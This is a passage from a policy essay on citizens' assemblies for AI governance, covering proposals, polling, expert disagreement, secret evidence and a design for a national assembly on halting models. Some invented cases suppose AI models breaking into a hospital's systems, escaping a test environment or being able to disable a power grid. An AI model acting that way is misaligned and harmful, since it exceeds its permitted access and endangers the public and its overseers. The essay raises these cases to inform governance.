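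*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a narrower plan for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would choose three constitutions for AI models, and companies would have to train a model on one of them to qualify for certain federal contracts. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for the council to consider. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would vet the submissions and could reconvene the council if changes in the technology made the rules outdated.

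Frazier's plan gives companies a real incentive to comply, since few would give up federal business. But this kind of constitution governs only how a model behaves, so a company could follow it faithfully and still train more powerful models as fast as it liked. CAISI would also help write the briefing and vet the choices, so an administration that opposed limits could steer the council without interfering with its vote.

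Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) summarises five options for citizen deliberation on AI: a citizens' review of international AI summits, a global assembly, local dialogues that follow a common framework and feed into a global report, online consultation, and an expert body that pays existing assemblies to take up AI. Under the last option, for example, a standing climate assembly could examine AI's environmental effects. That option would be easy to start, but nobody could expect a climate assembly to settle when to halt a model.

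### What to leave to specialists

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a 2026 blog post, argues that citizens are badly placed to diagnose an AI incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes dangerous information. If a model under test broke into a hospital's computers, for example, someone would have to find out how it got in and decide within hours whether to shut it down. The post considers citizens better placed to decide beforehand how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency. Afterwards, they could review whether officials kept within those limits.

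Rose (2026) divides the work similarly in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. The public would set values and priorities, and experts would turn them into workable rules and handle matters such as national security.

The division is sensible but not always clear-cut. An evaluator who decides that a model may fail one safety test in 20 is making a judgement about acceptable risk, even if the threshold appears in a technical annex. Assembly members would need to see such choices described in plain language.

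### Whether public consent is what is missing

At least in the United States, limits on AI start with much more public support than a nuclear waste store, which residents don't want. The table shows the results, in per cent, of five polls from 2026 that Hendrix collected.

| Poll | Date | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59 | 64 | 54 |
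| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55 | 68 | 41 |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77 | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 82 | 59 |

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Quinnipiac also found 86% of respondents would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". An assembly that recommended safety standards would therefore be recommending something most Americans already support.

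The polls are less useful as instructions to a legislator, because many people apparently haven't settled on a policy. Quinnipiac and CBS asked similar questions about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. Only Quinnipiac's wording mentioned evaluating safety, which may explain much of the gap, although the pollsters' methods and the week's news could also have contributed. The share who wanted companies to stop altogether was 30% in one poll and 12% in the other.

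Rose notes that nearly eight in ten Americans consider regulation urgent but agree little on whom to trust with it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, adds that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. An assembly could turn the general wish for limits into a specific mandate that names the tests a company must pass and who can stop it if it fails.

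Public consent could still weaken later, because none of the five questions asked people to give up anything in particular. In early 2019, most French people also wanted action on climate change, but they overwhelmingly rejected a carbon tax. A limit on AI might delay a medicine, cancel a data centre that a town was counting on, or leave workers with weaker tools than their foreign competitors. Republicans would probably object first, since only 41% of them told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. An assembly would do most good if its members had to weigh these trade-offs, because a mandate reached without considering them might not last beyond the first time development was halted.

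### Who would have to act

In the United States, the federal government is a bigger obstacle to limits on frontier AI than public opinion. Austin recounts that Trump warned developers of frontier models that they could face criminal or regulatory action for slowing down. David Sacks, the White House science adviser, told them they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). In late September, the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves.

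OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a government agency supervises the brokers' organisation, but none would supervise the AI body.

In the sceptics' formula, *v* is what a recommendation is worth to the government. For a binding limit under this administration, *v* is far below zero, and an assembly that the administration didn't commission would probably add little.

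Landemore argues that a global constitution could work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip arrangements. That threat works only if the participants control something the others need, and they would have less to withhold without the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. Norms that take decades to build also don't suit a plan that she justifies by saying time is short.

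The Senate could also commission an assembly and hold hearings on its report. Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, and Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The president could still veto any law that followed.

California may be a more promising authority to commission an assembly. Its governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for organisations that audit AI and one creating a register of auditors. He also asked a group of experts whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). About three quarters of Californians surveyed that spring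 wanted the government to require testing. The state could also put the experts' question to an assembly and act on the answer, as far as federal law allowed.

Whoever commissions an assembly, someone has to keep pressing for its recommendations after it ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to enduring publics. A union or a party, for example, can punish a minister who breaks a promise two years later. For its limits to last, an assembly will probably need such allies, even if choosing them makes it look less independent.

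### Keeping up with the models

The French climate convention took 27 months from Macron's announcement to a law, and an AI company can replace its best model several times in that period. Deliberation can go faster, and the European panel on democratic resilience met three times in three months while more than 500 local events and an online platform gathered ideas from the wider public (The Brussels Times). But that process did not end in a law, and three months is still slow compared with a model release, which a company can announce in a morning.

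Advocates have several replies to the objection that assemblies are too slow. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that slowing things down just enough to reach a legitimate and safe decision may be part of the purpose. That works only if the companies wait for the decision. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes standing panels that could reconvene quickly, and Frazier's council could meet again during its two-year term. Returning members wouldn't need to be taught the subject again, but the longer they serve, the less they resemble the general public.

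An assembly could write a standing rule that officials apply within days, rather than ruling on individual models itself. The rule would have to describe dangerous results, such as a model that can carry out a large cyberattack unaided, because a rule about the size of models would soon be out of date. Frazier makes the same point about legislation. The rule might not cover a new kind of danger, so officials would also need a short-term emergency power and a duty to bring the case back to the assembly's members.

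### When experts disagree

AI researchers disagree even about whether advanced AI could escape human control, whereas economists mostly agree about carbon taxes. An assembly can't settle the question of control by majority vote, and critics might reasonably ask what lay members could add.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a similar dispute in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for splicing genes from different species. Leading scientists publicly disagreed about the danger. The city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended at a conference the year before (Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026)).

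The Observer article credits these rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge, but their effect is hard to separate from the pull of Harvard and MIT. The city also picked its board members rather than drawing lots, and it controlled the laboratory's site. Still, the case shows that lay people can reach a usable decision while specialists are arguing. The board members chose precautions without deciding which scientists were right.

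An assembly on AI could do the same if it first worked out whether the experts' disagreement affected the decision. Suppose a three-month halt would cost the country €2 billion, and the accident it might prevent would cost €500 billion. On cost alone, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 0.4 percentage points (2/500). If the least worried expert thinks the halt would lower it by one point and the most worried says ten, both have reason to support the halt. If their estimates run from 0.01 to 5 points, whether the halt is worthwhile depends on whose estimate is right. The members then have to judge how much to pay for caution, which is the sort of question advocates want them to answer.

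Many members would reject these calculations because they treat a catastrophe as just a large financial loss, and experts may be unable to give reliable estimates. Organisers should therefore have the experts question each other in front of the members and say what evidence would change their minds. The French vaccine juries showed that inviting critics can make a fringe view look stronger than it is. It is harder to say which views on AI are fringe, so supporters and opponents of limits should each choose some of the speakers.

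### Secret evidence

Some of the relevant evidence is secret because it could help an attacker or a competitor. Whoever holds it can mislead an assembly by releasing only the alarming or only the reassuring parts, just as an organiser can by leaving out the one expert who has doubts.

Hickok and Rotenberg want open proceedings even on security matters. Rotenberg testified to the September 11 commission, which recognised the importance of public hearings. By contrast, Senator Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI in 2023. Technology executives had access to senators, but the press and public could not check the claims made there. Hickok and Rotenberg think this secrecy contributed to the legislation's failure, though Schumer blamed Republicans for withdrawing.

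*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, suggests another approach. An AI agent could represent each citizen in many more discussions than the person could attend, including ones that rely on information that companies and governments can't share. The researchers tested the idea with 746 people, who used three methods to divide a budget between AI safety priorities. In the first, the participant talked directly with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and spoke on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

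Most people preferred to take part themselves. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. That is a good result for a quick substitute, but it measures how participants felt about the process, not whether anyone else would accept its results. In simulations, agents also had more influence if they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and the choice of AI model mattered too. If an agent saw secret evidence, its owner could not check how it had used that evidence, so trusting the agent would closely resemble Lafont's blind deference.

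Secrecy matters less if assembly members write the rule and specialists apply it. Members can decide what officials should do about a model that can carry out a cyberattack without knowing how the attack works, but they need to know how often the tests miss dangerous models or wrongly flag safe ones. A few security-cleared examiners, some chosen by opponents of limits, could read the secret files and certify that the public summary was fair.

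### Speaking for the world

Patel and Wilson (2025) argue in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that frontier AI needs global rules because it could affect everyone. They helped set up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly. It launched in 2024 with backers including Brazil and Ireland, and they planned for it to take up AI in early 2026.

It would be hard to persuade the governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, to accept a global lottery. In an assembly of 150 that matched the world's population, about 26 members would come from China and six from the United States. An American president could easily dismiss a vote by 144 foreigners. Chinese members might be unable to speak freely, and Eunews reports that Beijing has already responded to the call for a slowdown by warning against fearmongering.

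Lafont's objection is especially strong here because people in the world's 195 or so countries share no parliament that could correct the assembly's mistakes. Landemore offers partial answers. Her consultation would report regional differences instead of a single average, and referendums could give people outside the assembly a vote. The community assemblies in the Citizens' Track on AI could also involve more people.

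The plan for a witness requires less than consent. Washington and Beijing would both have to believe the witness, but it would not have to speak for billions of people, as a representative would. Neither government has said it would believe such a witness.

### A national assembly on halting a model

A national assembly avoids the problem of global representation and reports to a body that can pass laws. The following design is for a country where at least one company trains frontier models and parliament is willing to commission an assembly. A country without such a company could use the design only for limits on releasing models, since it can't stop training abroad. Even where a country can limit training, companies might move it elsewhere, and the assembly's members should hear evidence about how likely that is.

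Parliament would ask: "Under what conditions, if any, should the state be able to stop a company from training or releasing an AI model?" A committee with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of limits would agree the wording. Members would rank four options, once for training and once for release:

1. The state has no power to halt a model, and courts deal with any harm afterwards.
2. Companies must submit to independent tests and publish the results, but decide for themselves whether to go ahead.
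3. A regulator can halt a model for up to 90 days if it fails the tests, and parliament can extend the halt.
4. Companies need a licence before they start training or release a model above a set level of danger.

Members could add their own options. Organisers would publish how every option fared against every other, so nobody could get the result they wanted by choosing the order of votes.

The members would also judge ten invented cases. In one, a model escapes from its test environment once in 200 attempts but does no damage, and the company says it has fixed the fault. In another, two out of three evaluators think a model could disable a power grid, and the third thinks the test was unrealistic. If 80% of members would halt the second model and only 30% the first, officials would know roughly when the public's representatives want a model halted, which is more useful to a regulator than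 a recommendation that AI should be safe.

The assembly would have 150 members, with quotas for trust in government and attitudes to AI as well as the usual traits. Supporters and opponents of limits would each pick a third of the speakers and the members would pick the rest. The timetable could look like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | Parliament adopts the question and promises a vote; researchers survey the public |
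| Months 1–2 | Organisers draw the members and publish the evidence |
| Months 3–5 | Members meet for six weekends |
| Month 6 | Members vote and publish their report, including minority views |
| Month 7 | Researchers survey the public again |
| By month 8 | The government answers each recommendation with reasons |
| By month 10 | Parliament votes on a bill in the members' wording, beside any government alternative |
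| Month 24 | Members review how officials have used the power; researchers repeat the survey |

Parliament would remain free to vote no. If its leaders already expect to ignore the report, they should not convene the assembly, because ignoring advice did harm in the Flemish experiment. During the ten months, companies would continue to release models under existing law. Parliament could pass a temporary emergency power first, but that power should expire on the day of the vote so that it doesn't settle the question in advance.

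The second survey, the main test of consent, should concentrate on people who oppose the members' preferred option and tell a random half of them about the assembly. All respondents would also read the opponents' best argument, which most earlier experiments left out. To detect a five-point difference in acceptance reliably, researchers need about 1,570 opponents in each half. If 30% of the public is opposed, they would have to survey roughly 10,500 people. The first Irish experiment implied a gain of about eight points, so a five-point target allows for a smaller gain when people also read the opposing argument.

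Organisers should publish their reading of the possible results before the members first meet:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Members reject any power to halt, and parliament accepts this | The process succeeded, although supporters of limits lost |
| Opponents who hear of the assembly are at least five points readier to accept the rule | The assembly can help to win consent |
| Only people who already wanted limits respond to it | It encouraged supporters and did nothing for consent |
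| Opponents don't respond, but parliament passes limits it had previously avoided | It gave politicians cover or a mandate |
| The government misses its deadline or gives no reasons | It sidelined the assembly |
| Opponents accept the rule in the survey but most demand its repeal after the first halt | The survey measured good intentions |

The final row can't be filled in until a regulator stops a model that people want to use. If that hasn't happened by month 24, the researchers should wait and repeat the survey when it does.
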